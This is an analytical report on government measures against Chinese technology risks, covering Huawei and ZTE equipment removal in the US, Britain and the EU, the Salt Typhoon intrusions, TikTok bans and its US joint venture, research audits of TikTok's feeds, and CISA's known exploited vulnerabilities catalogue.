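The removal programme, known as "rip and replace", began with far too little money. The estimate in 2020 was $1.8 billion, but carriers then applied for $5.6 billion, according to TechYes' *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, which covered only 38 percent of the $4.98 billion in costs that the FCC accepted as reasonable after reviewing the applications.

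By January 2024, five participants had removed, replaced and disposed of all their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that almost 40 percent of the providers could not finish without more money. TechYes reported that she also said several might have to shut down, which could leave some areas without service.

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow $3.08 billion to cover the shortfall, bringing total funding to about $5 billion. Carriers with two million customers or fewer could then recover all their approved costs, and they had until 8 May 2026 to finish the work. The FCC later repaid the loan from a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

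The pace then picked up sharply. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported 53 projects completed by June 2026, up from 13 in the FCC's previous report six months earlier. Full funding and a deadline arrived together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Some of the projects that finished in 2026 must also have started well before then, because construction takes time.

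A lack of money delayed carriers, but so did problems that more money could not quickly solve. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by the end of May the agency had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the original $1.9 billion budget. That budget could still have been too small, because payments lag behind the work and a carrier that can count on reimbursement for only 38 percent of its costs would be reckless to order a whole new network. Meanwhile, about 35 percent of carriers filing progress reports had trouble obtaining replacement equipment, double the share six months before. Others were short of workers, held up by weather or waiting for permits, including some for work on federal land.

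Most of the unfinished projects received more time. The FCC extended 26 deadlines in May and four more in June, according to *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026). Level 3, a large internet backbone operator, has until May 2027. Unlike most big American carriers, it used equipment from the Chinese makers, and the remaining money covered only about 30 percent of its approved costs.

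The completion figure relies on certificates that carriers file themselves. The FCC inspects some carriers, but in May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a provider that paid $11,000 to settle after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment. These penalties are far smaller than the sums carriers can claim, although a company that breaks the rules and does not correct the problem may have to return all its funding.

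The 53 finished projects are 42 percent of the total, but the share of equipment removed may be different, because a project can cover a handful of masts or several hundred and the FCC's total does not weight them by size. The total also leaves out networks whose owners never applied. In August 2026, a House investigation found that Chinese telecom companies still had footholds in American networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*). The US government has meanwhile kept adding restrictions, and in June it extended its equipment ban to older products (Li, 2026, *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*).

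### Britain inspected Huawei before banning it

Britain let its carriers buy from Huawei on condition that specialists could examine the products. An evaluation centre opened in 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei paid for the centre, whose security-cleared staff reviewed equipment and software bound for British networks and gave the results to the carriers and the government. In 2012, Rogers and Ruppersberger doubted that the arrangement would work in the United States, where the market was much bigger.

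In 2019 the centre's oversight board, led by British cybersecurity officials, reported that the centre had found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were manageable. The defects looked like careless work, and the board did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. They were still dangerous, because any competent attacker can exploit sloppy code, and such code also makes a deliberate flaw harder to recognise.

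Even so, in January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei components in the less sensitive parts of its networks, despite heavy American lobbying, as Fortune (2020) reported. It capped Huawei's share of those parts at 35 percent. In May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products that would have to use unfamiliar substitute chips. In July the government reversed the decision, telling carriers to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

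An American export rule led Britain to decide to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G network, after years of American warnings had failed to do so. The rule changed the product that Britain was inspecting, which undermined the case for inspection. Parliament then passed a law giving ministers power over network suppliers, and in 2022 the government sent legally binding orders to 35 operators. The government expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G network by two to three years.

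British carriers have no equivalent of the American fund and must pay to replace the equipment themselves. In return they got more than seven years, long enough to replace much of it when it would have been due for renewal anyway. But a product the government considers too risky to buy may stay in use until the end of 2027. The ban also left British carriers relying mainly on two Nordic suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Relying on them is much safer politically, but a fault at either company would now affect more of the country.

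### The EU's voluntary toolbox

EU governments agreed on a voluntary "toolbox" of measures for 5G networks the day after Britain's January decision. The toolbox allowed them to exclude companies based in non-democratic countries from certain core components, but it did not recommend a blanket ban. Governments had until 30 April 2020 to put the measures into effect.

Most EU member states did not restrict Huawei or ZTE by that date or for years afterwards. In 2023 the Commission found that 10 had imposed restrictions and three were preparing laws, in a text that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) also published. In August 2024 a Commission spokesperson put the number with restrictions at 11 (Kroet, 2024, *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE*). By January 2026 it was 13 of 27 (The Next Web, *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*). Henna Virkkunen,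 the commissioner responsible, said, "It didn't work on a voluntary basis."

Her verdict is fair if the aim was common protection across the EU. But the toolbox gave governments that wanted to act a justification for doing so. The European Commission publicly called their exclusions of Huawei and ZTE "justified and compliant with the 5G Toolbox", and it applied the same criteria to its own communications systems. The count also combines very different measures. Germany agreed with its carriers in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, but gave them until the end of 2029 to replace the software that manages the masts and antennas.

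In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act to make removal compulsory. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* calls this "mandatory derisking" of mobile networks. Carriers would have at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The period would begin when the EU published its list of high-risk suppliers, so any delay in agreeing on the list would also delay removal.

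Carriers have fought the proposal mainly over its cost. In September, 17 telecom executives, including the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, signed a letter putting the cost of replacement at up to €40 billion. Euronews covered their campaign in *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026), and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered it favorably in *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026). The executives have an incentive to quote the top of the range because their companies would have to pay. However, the American experience supports a high figure, since carriers' claims there came to three times the first estimate.

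Governments also object on legal grounds. National security is a matter for member states under the EU treaties, and an adviser to the EU's top court reaffirmed this in *Elisa Eesti*, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* reported that Germany and Spain wanted to make the decision themselves. They also feared Chinese retaliation and higher costs for AI infrastructure. When telecoms ministers debated the proposal on 9 June, several called the exclusion of suppliers its most sensitive part, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that governments also wanted a more flexible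 deadline that accounted for the state of each network and the available alternatives.

By early December, EU governments had reportedly weakened the plan further. The Commission had wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which would have let the EU treat suppliers tied to those countries as high-risk. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, governments dropped this because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban or remove the equipment of individual companies. The change should make little difference to Huawei and ZTE, which would be the first companies on any list. It matters more for lesser-known Chinese suppliers, because officials would have to build a separate case against each one. The revised act is not yet law, and for now each government still decides whether to exclude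 Huawei.

### Salt Typhoon and the limits of a supplier ban

In the autumn of 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into several of the country's biggest phone companies. The group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine US carriers as victims, and AT&T and Verizon had confirmed being targeted.

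Most of the hacked carriers had kept Huawei out of their networks. The hackers used stolen passwords and well-known flaws in other suppliers' equipment. In August 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries listed flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. Fixes were already available, and the agencies had seen no sign that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw. At one carrier, according to the White House, one administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

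China thus got much of what the committee had feared, but through American-made equipment rather than Huawei's. A critic could conclude that the billions spent on the bans went to the wrong problem. The rip-and-replace program mainly paid small carriers with few customers to remove equipment, while the most damaging known intrusion took place at large carriers that had little or nothing to remove.

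Defenders of the bans reply that control by a supplier and poor security are separate risks. A carrier can install a missing update or cancel a stolen password, but it cannot fix a supplier that obeys a hostile government, because the supplier writes the updates. A supplier under orders would also not have to break in, and its access would look like ordinary maintenance. The risk also depends on where the equipment is. In 2022, CNN reported an FBI finding that Huawei equipment on rural masts near military bases could capture and disrupt communications about America's nuclear weapons. There is no public proof that anyone used it this way, but taking the equipment down removes the possibility. A mast beside a missile field may therefore deserve more attention than its number of customers alone would justify.

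The reply is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the one politicians usually make. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a carrier faces a 10 percent chance each year that a hostile state will spy on it through its supplier, and a separate 30 percent chance that the same state will break in through poor security. The chance of at least one of these is 37 percent. Banning the supplier lowers it to 30 percent, while keeping the supplier and halving the other risk lowers it to 23.5 percent. The ban helps, but in this example the carrier should improve its security first.

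The real chances are unknown, and the two risks are not fully independent. A state that loses its access through a supplier will probably try harder to break in, which makes the ban less useful than the calculation suggests. But the British inspectors found that Huawei's code was poor, so replacing its equipment may reduce both risks if the new equipment is better made. No published study compares intrusions at rural carriers before and after they replaced their equipment.

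The FCC does not try to measure whether its rip and replace program has made networks harder to spy on. The program's performance goals concern how quickly the FCC handles claims and how much money it pays out improperly. The FCC does well on both, and starts reviewing a claim after 1.73 days on average.

In November 2025, under new leadership, the commission also revoked a ruling aimed at the weakness that Salt Typhoon had exploited. The ruling, issued that January, held that existing law required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The commission justified the reversal by saying that carriers had already agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily.

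## TikTok: bans on government devices and the attempt to close the app

TikTok is a short-video app that ByteDance, a Beijing company, launched outside China in 2017. By 2024 it had about 170 million users in the United States. Unlike Huawei's switches and masts, TikTok is something people chose to install on their own phones, so a government that bans it takes away an app its own voters use. From late 2022 many Western governments banned it from official devices but let the public keep using it. India had already banned it for everyone in 2020, and in 2024 the United States passed a law that could lead to a similar ban.

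Officials feared that ByteDance might give users' data to the Chinese state, and that it might influence what the public believes by adjusting the recommendation algorithm, the software that chooses each user's next video.

### Data that reached ByteDance staff in China

In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported on leaked recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, in which TikTok employees said that engineers in China had accessed American users' data. That December, ByteDance admitted that some of its staff had looked up the accounts of journalists, including a Financial Times reporter, to find out which employees were leaking to them. The staff compared IP addresses to see whether a reporter and a suspected source had been in the same place. ByteDance dismissed four people. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China.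 TikTok had told the regulator for years that it did not store such data there, then discovered that it had stored some.

Access from China was therefore real, but no public evidence shows that ByteDance passed American users' data to Beijing. A former ByteDance executive alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Communist Party officials had used the company's data to follow protesters in Hong Kong. ByteDance denied the allegation.

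The journalists' case comes closest to what officials feared, because employees used location clues against named people. It also shows a weakness of device bans, since an official who keeps TikTok off a work phone but carries a private phone with the app still gives away the same location. The ban usefully protects the files, contacts and messages on the work phone, but much of what ByteDance could learn about an official comes from the official's private life.

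### What researchers found in searches and feeds

The evidence that China shaped what Americans saw is weaker. When TikTok challenged the 2024 law, the U.S. government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it said ByteDance had censored content in other countries at Beijing's demand. NASK, Poland's state research institute for digital networks, gave a legal reason for concern in *Algorithm Manipulation* (2026): Chinese rules from 2022 require recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" in line with official messaging. Those rules apply to services inside China, where ByteDance offers a separate app, but they show what the Chinese government expects of an algorithm.

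The most direct test of slant about China came from Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*. In July 2024 they created 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as American 16-year-olds. Each account searched for one of four words that are sensitive in China ("Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen"), and the researchers collected up to 300 videos per word and platform. Two analysts classified each of the 3,435 results separately, and a third settled their disagreements. Adding the four searches together gives these shares:

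| Type of video | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of the Chinese government | 8% | 47% | 29% |
| Favourable to it | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant to the search | 53% | 5% | 10% |

TikTok returned much less criticism of China, but not an unusual amount of praise. Irrelevant videos appeared in place of the criticism. In the Xinjiang search, 69 percent of TikTok's results were irrelevant and 2 percent were critical.

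Finkelstein and colleagues compared likes to test whether users' preferences could explain the search results. Critical videos on TikTok averaged about 114,000 likes and favourable ones about 28,000, yet the searches returned three times as many favourable videos as critical ones. The researchers took this mismatch as a sign of manipulation, since a platform designed to hold attention should show people what they like.

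The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves the cause of the gap open. The averages cover only the videos that the search returned, and a few viral ones can raise an average sharply. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" also stopped after 158 results, which could mean suppression or could mean that people who criticise Beijing avoid posting on a Chinese-owned app. The classification may have affected the result too, since the analysts counted ordinary news coverage of the 1989 massacre as neutral and scenic pictures of the square as favourable. I doubt that these problems explain a gap as wide as 8 percent against 47.

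The same researchers surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether the app changed their minds or whether people who were already less worried about China were more willing to use it.

Some pro-China content also does not depend on who owns TikTok's algorithm. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) started from more than 20,000 accounts that had used the hashtag "#China" and classified 204 as pro-China foreign influencers. These influencers can also post on Instagram and YouTube, and a change in TikTok's ownership would not stop them.

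In a larger study of American party politics, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran hundreds of automated accounts that posed as users in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos to signal a preference, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Over 27 weeks and more than 280,000 recommendations, Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, most of it attacking Democrats. Differences in likes, views and shares did not explain the gap.

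The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) used only 323 of its 567 runs. The rest did not meet the researchers' criteria, partly because TikTok's bot detection shut accounts down. The researchers could classify only the 23 percent of distinct videos that came with an English transcript, though they checked that those videos resembled the rest. Their design can detect a skew but cannot explain it, and nothing in the results suggests that Beijing was involved. The study does show that a feed can noticeably favor one party during an election while neither users nor regulators have a way to find out why.

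### Bans on official devices

The US Army and Navy barred TikTok from their phones in December 2019. Congress extended the rule to the whole executive branch in December 2022 through the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, and by the end of 2023 more than thirty states had similar rules. StateScoop's *Why state efforts to ban DeepSeek are different from the TikTok bans* describes some of these state rules as the model for later bans on DeepSeek.

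Other governments followed within weeks of one another. On 23 February 2023 the European Commission gave its staff until 15 March to remove TikTok from their work phones, and from private phones on which they used the Commission's own apps. Canada banned it from government devices a few days later, and Britain did so in mid-March. France instead barred all recreational apps, including games and Netflix, from civil servants' work phones. The French rule is easier to defend as an ordinary security precaution because it does not require proving anything about ByteDance. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that she considered it reasonable to keep such apps off government devices but objected to singling out Chinese products while other threats to official data went unaddressed.

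Many public universities in states with bans also blocked TikTok on campus networks. Students could get around the block by switching their phones from Wi-Fi to mobile data, so it mostly moved the traffic to mobile networks. The restrictions were harder on academics, and in Texas professors at public universities could not use the app on university equipment even to study it. A group of researchers sued, but a federal judge upheld the ban in December 2023. The ban made it harder for these universities to investigate one of the two harms that worried the state.

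None of this visibly slowed national use. The Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of American adults used TikTok in 2021, 33 percent in 2023 and 37 percent in 2025. Pew switched from telephone to online and postal surveys after 2021, which may explain part of the first increase. It also found in September 2025 that one in five Americans regularly got news on the app, a result cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share who regularly got news there had reached 39 percent by 2024.

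Use might have grown faster without the bans, but the federal ban could have little direct effect on the number of users. Even if all of the roughly three million federal civilian employees had used TikTok and then quit entirely, the app would have lost fewer than 2 percent of its 170 million US users. The public did not become warier of the app either. Pew found that support for banning TikTok altogether fell from 50 percent of adults in March 2023 to 32 percent in the summer of 2024.

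Politicians used TikTok even as the government restricted it. President Biden's campaign opened an account in February 2024, two months before he signed the law that could close the app. The White House opened an official account in August 2025, when the ban on federal devices was still in force. Staff could comply by running the account from a phone the government did not own. Officials had a reason to use TikTok, since many young voters were on it and harder to reach elsewhere, but it is difficult to persuade the public that an app is dangerous while using it to talk to them.

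### India closes the app in a day

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a fight with Chinese soldiers on the disputed border. App stores removed TikTok, internet providers blocked it, and ByteDance shut off the service for about 200 million Indian users. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

American companies quickly offered replacements. Instagram began testing Reels, a short-video feed, in India within ten days of the ban, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts that September. Indian apps such as Josh, Moj and Chingari also gained tens of millions of downloads. Some users went to another Chinese app, Snack Video, which climbed the download charts until India banned it in November. Download counts overstate how many people kept using the replacements, because someone who tries four and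 keeps one is counted four times.

Creators had more to lose than viewers because they could not take their followers with them. Reporters who tracked TikTok performers from villages and small towns found that many never rebuilt their audiences on Instagram, whose Indian users were wealthier and more urban. Professional creators with a following on several platforms adapted more easily.

India's ban worked as measured by use of the app. ByteDance could no longer observe Indian users or influence what they watched, and most of the alternatives that lasted were American or Indian. But closing an app does not retrieve data already on the company's servers. In March 2023, Forbes reported that ByteDance and TikTok employees could still look up information that the app had collected from Indians before the ban.

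India also acted under conditions that few democracies share. It was in a military crisis, used an existing power to block websites, and did not have to defend the decision in a long public trial. It banned dozens of Chinese apps at once and banned more as users found them, which removed the easiest substitutes.

### The American law and the Supreme Court

The United States had tried to force TikTok out in the same summer. According to Sutherland and Dempsey, President Trump issued two orders against the app in August 2020. Courts blocked the first, President Biden repealed it in 2021, and officials then spent three years negotiating over the second. ByteDance proposed Project Texas, a plan to keep the app but store American data in the United States under the supervision of the software company Oracle.

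In April 2024 the House voted 360 to 58 for a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. Without a sale, app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or support the app after that date. An acceptable sale had to leave ByteDance and other owners from hostile countries with less than 20 percent of the American business. That business could also have no continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation over the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

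The law set fines for the companies that TikTok depended on, but not for its users. The fines could reach $5,000 per user, according to the journalist Charlie Savage. A company serving all 170 million American users could therefore owe up to $850 billion, a serious risk even for a company as large as Apple.

TikTok argued that the law violated the right to free speech. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge on 17 January 2025. The justices accepted that the government had good grounds to stop China from collecting sensitive information about so many Americans, and they concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. They therefore did not have to decide whether a government may close an app because it fears what people will see there, and that question is still unsettled.

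### The shutdown and the move to RedNote

In the days before the deadline, Americans began joining the Chinese social app Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 new users signed up in two days, and the app topped Apple's American download chart. Many said they had chosen a Chinese app in protest.

Users who moved from TikTok to Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote, faced a greater risk of both feared harms, Chinese access to their data and Chinese control over content. TikTok had spent years building a separate American operation and storing American data with Oracle. Xiaohongshu served mainly people in China, kept its data there and moderated content under Chinese censorship rules. Texas later barred RedNote from state devices, but the 2024 law named only ByteDance and TikTok, and the president would have had to use a separate procedure to add any other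 company.

TikTok stopped working in the United States late on 18 January. Searches for VPNs, tools that disguise a user's location, rose steeply, but a VPN alone often failed because TikTok also used information such as the country of the user's app-store account. Service returned within hours, on 19 January, but the app stayed out of Apple's and Google's stores until 13 February, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*.

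The episode shows that users will consider a riskier app when a government closes the one they like. It provides little evidence of how many would stay, because RedNote was in a language most of the newcomers could not read and TikTok was back before they had to choose. India's users had months to settle on a replacement, and most ended up on American and Indian services. A longer American shutdown might also have sent most people to Instagram and YouTube, which already had short-video feeds. Those feeds did not exist in India when its ban began.

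The store removal lasted about 25 days and was a weaker measure than the shutdown. It stopped new users from installing TikTok and existing users from updating it, but anyone who already had the app could keep using it. Without updates, the app would have become less safe, as with Kaspersky's software in the United States, and ByteDance would have kept receiving data.

### A law that nobody enforced

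On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause four times that year while his officials looked for a buyer.

A later government could still have sued app stores and hosting companies for what they did during the pause in enforcement. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore wrote to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others. In her letter to Apple, which the Justice Department released, she said that the company had "committed no violation of the Act", and she gave up any claims the United States might have had against it. Rozenshtein (2025) reported in *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* that the letters were based on the president's finding that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs.

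Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that this theory would let a president cancel Congress's foreign affairs laws whenever he found them inconvenient. The objection is serious because Congress had passed the law by a large majority on the ground that TikTok threatened national security, and the Supreme Court had agreed, yet the president then cited national security as his reason for letting the app keep operating. A simpler, political explanation is that he had come to like the app. A Reuters story carried by Hiru News noted that he regularly touted his popularity on it.

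For a year, TikTok remained fully available in the United States despite a law banning it market-wide. If the data risk was as serious as the government had told the Supreme Court, it was still that serious at the end of the year.

### The joint venture

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, from the investment firm Silver Lake, describes the new ownership and board. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the legal limit. According to DW, new investors, including some with smaller stakes, hold 50 percent in total, and existing ByteDance investors hold the remaining 30.1 percent. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board, which includes TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew.

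The joint venture controls American users' data and decides what content to remove. It has committed to retraining the recommendation algorithm on American data and keeping it in Oracle's cloud, with Oracle helping to inspect the source code. ByteDance's side of the business still runs advertising, e-commerce and the American app's connection to the rest of the world. Targeted advertising normally depends on knowing what people watch, so the amount of data that passes between the joint venture and ByteDance's side is very important.

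Fortune (2026) found that the venture largely follows Project Texas, the plan for domestic storage, an independent board and code inspections that ByteDance had offered before the law. The main difference it found is ownership, which matters because new shareholders can dismiss a manager who takes instructions from Beijing. But inspectors would still struggle to find hidden code, as Gertz and Sherman warned.

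Investors in TikTok's competitors go further in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026). They allege that the deal preserved the "operational relationship" that Congress had prohibited, and that ByteDance can still take data from American users and push propaganda on them. A former employee approached the investors' lawyers about joining the case. These are allegations by plaintiffs with money at stake, but if a court ordered the companies to hand over documents, it could learn much more than any outside researcher has.

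*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compared TikTok's 2024 and 2026 privacy policies. The 2024 policy allowed other companies in the corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed", and the 2026 policy dropped that limit. A policy describes what a company permits itself to do, which may be more than it does. Even so, one would expect a deal meant to isolate American data to tighten this limit rather than remove it.

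On 10 March 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that the American version of TikTok no longer posed the risks behind the 2022 device ban. It relied on statements in a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. The White House then told agencies they could let staff download the app on official phones. The Office of Legal Counsel put its advice into a formal opinion in July, and Vought withdrew the old guidance on 10 August. Each agency may still refuse to allow the app, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by WHMI, a Michigan radio station.

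The device ban covered TikTok and any successor service from ByteDance or a company that ByteDance owned. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed the idea that ByteDance no longer "owned" a company in which it holds nearly a fifth of the shares. The lawyers' reading is defensible, because people do not usually say that a minority shareholder owns a company. It is more concerning that a security rule lapsed on the word of the firm it was aimed at, when agencies could easily have kept the app off work phones.

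### Measurements since the sale

Fear of manipulation continued after the sale, now directed at the new American owners. Within days, users accused them of hiding videos that criticised President Trump and his immigration raids.

Eight academics tested the accusation in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, using what New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) described as more than 100,000 videos. Posts about the immigration agency ICE collapsed on 25 January, along with posts about recipes and the Oscars, and all of them began to recover about a day later. That pattern fits TikTok's explanation, a data centre failure during a winter storm, much better than it fits censorship. However, the researchers could not see individual users' feeds or rule out that a small number of posts were suppressed.

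In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) followed 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April 2026 and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour. They tested whether accounts on one side of an issue, such as Trump's critics, reached fewer people relative to their number of followers. They found no significant gap when they compared whole accounts. The gap appeared extremely statistically significant when they treated every hourly count as separate evidence, but a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the thousands of counts contained very little independent information.

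They also tested both methods by assigning accounts to the two sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The hourly method still reported a significant difference 95 percent of the time, while comparing accounts did so about 4 percent of the time. Advocacy groups and some published studies have pooled individual posts in a similar way, which is a reason for caution about earlier claims of bias in either direction.

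Ibrahim and Girmay's reassuring result also has limits. With only 25 to 31 accounts on the two main topics, they could rule out only a large effect, one that would put a random account from the favoured side ahead of a random account from the other about three times in four. A platform could tilt an election argument with a much smaller effect. Ibrahim and Girmay also had no measurements from before the sale. The 2024 experiments on partisan recommendations do not fill that gap, because they recorded what test accounts saw in their feeds, whereas the 2026 study recorded how many views real accounts received. Findings about TikTok also date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites earlier research that found such audits hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

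Neither study done after the sale covered Tibet, Xinjiang or Tiananmen, the topics that had led people to suspect Chinese influence. Researchers could repeat the 2024 searches with new accounts in the United States and in Canada or Britain, where ByteDance still runs TikTok. If criticism of China had become easier to find only in the American app, the change of ownership would be the most likely cause.

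## The US list of exploited software flaws: an order for agencies, advice for everyone else

The US government publishes its list of exploited software flaws to everyone at the same time but requires only government agencies to act on it. This makes it easier to compare advice with orders than in the cases of Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok, where warnings and bans came years apart or in different countries.

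Since November 2021, CISA has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued under the same legal power as the 2017 Kaspersky directive, required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. CISA (2021) "strongly" recommended that companies and state and local governments prioritise the same flaws, but it had no authority to require this. In June 2026 a new directive replaced 22-01. It kept the list, which is still binding on federal civilian agencies and advisory for everyone else.

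### How a flaw gets on the list

CISA's *BOD 22-01* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a number in the public register of known vulnerabilities (a CVE number). There must be reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, even a failed one; a laboratory demonstration does not count. There must also be a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker.

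The evidence comes from security companies, researchers, foreign governments and CISA's own work on break-ins. CISA analysts also search public reports every day. The agency says it updates the list within 24 hours of learning of an attack, and it removes an entry only if the software fix causes more trouble than the flaw.

*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), using data updated to October 2026, counted 244,134 flaws published since April 2021, of which only 1,007, or 0.41 percent, were on the list. Half of those were added within 15 days of publication, but a quarter took 117 days or more. Of the flaws that attackers exploit, CISA says they use 42 percent on the day of disclosure, so an agency that meets every deadline may still patch too late.

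### Deadlines and checks

Under Directive 22-01, agencies had six months to fix flaws numbered before 2021 and two weeks to fix newer ones, unless CISA set a different date because of a grave risk. But *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that most deadlines since early 2022 have been three weeks. CISA gave no waivers. An agency that could not fix a machine in time had to take it off the network or isolate it.

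Agencies reported their progress through a federal dashboard that collects data from their systems automatically, or every two weeks by hand if they had not connected to it. CISA also scanned agencies' internet-facing systems from outside, though these scans miss flaws deeper in a network. Each year CISA reported on compliance to the homeland security secretary, the White House budget director and the national cyber director. The order was legally binding, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty.

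Its successor, Directive 26-04, sorts flaws by urgency. An agency must consider whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In the worst cases the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

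CISA found that only 1 percent of agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days and that more than 60 percent could wait for an upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Chris Butera, the CISA official responsible, said agencies would be able to meet the three-day deadline, but the law firm Wiley called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

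Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, but CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order covering software that runs many websites, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. The available studies of repair speed all concern the older directive.

### The effect of being told

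If organisations with no obligation to fix listed flaws still fix them faster than unlisted ones, the listing may have persuaded them. If agencies, which are obliged to fix listed flaws, do so faster than everyone else, the obligation may have had a further effect.

The largest public study of both questions is Edwards's report for Bitsight, the company that also counted leftover Kaspersky installations. Bitsight scanned 1.4 million organisations around the world during 2023. It could recognise 7,772 flaws from outside their networks, including 195 on CISA's list, about a fifth of the list at the time. For each flaw at each organisation, it recorded the dates of its first and last observations and whether the flaw was gone by the last one.

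Many flaws were still open when the study ended, and leaving them out would have made repairs look faster than they were. So Edwards used survival analysis, which counts an unrepaired flaw as having lasted at least as long as the researchers tracked it. The median repair time was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

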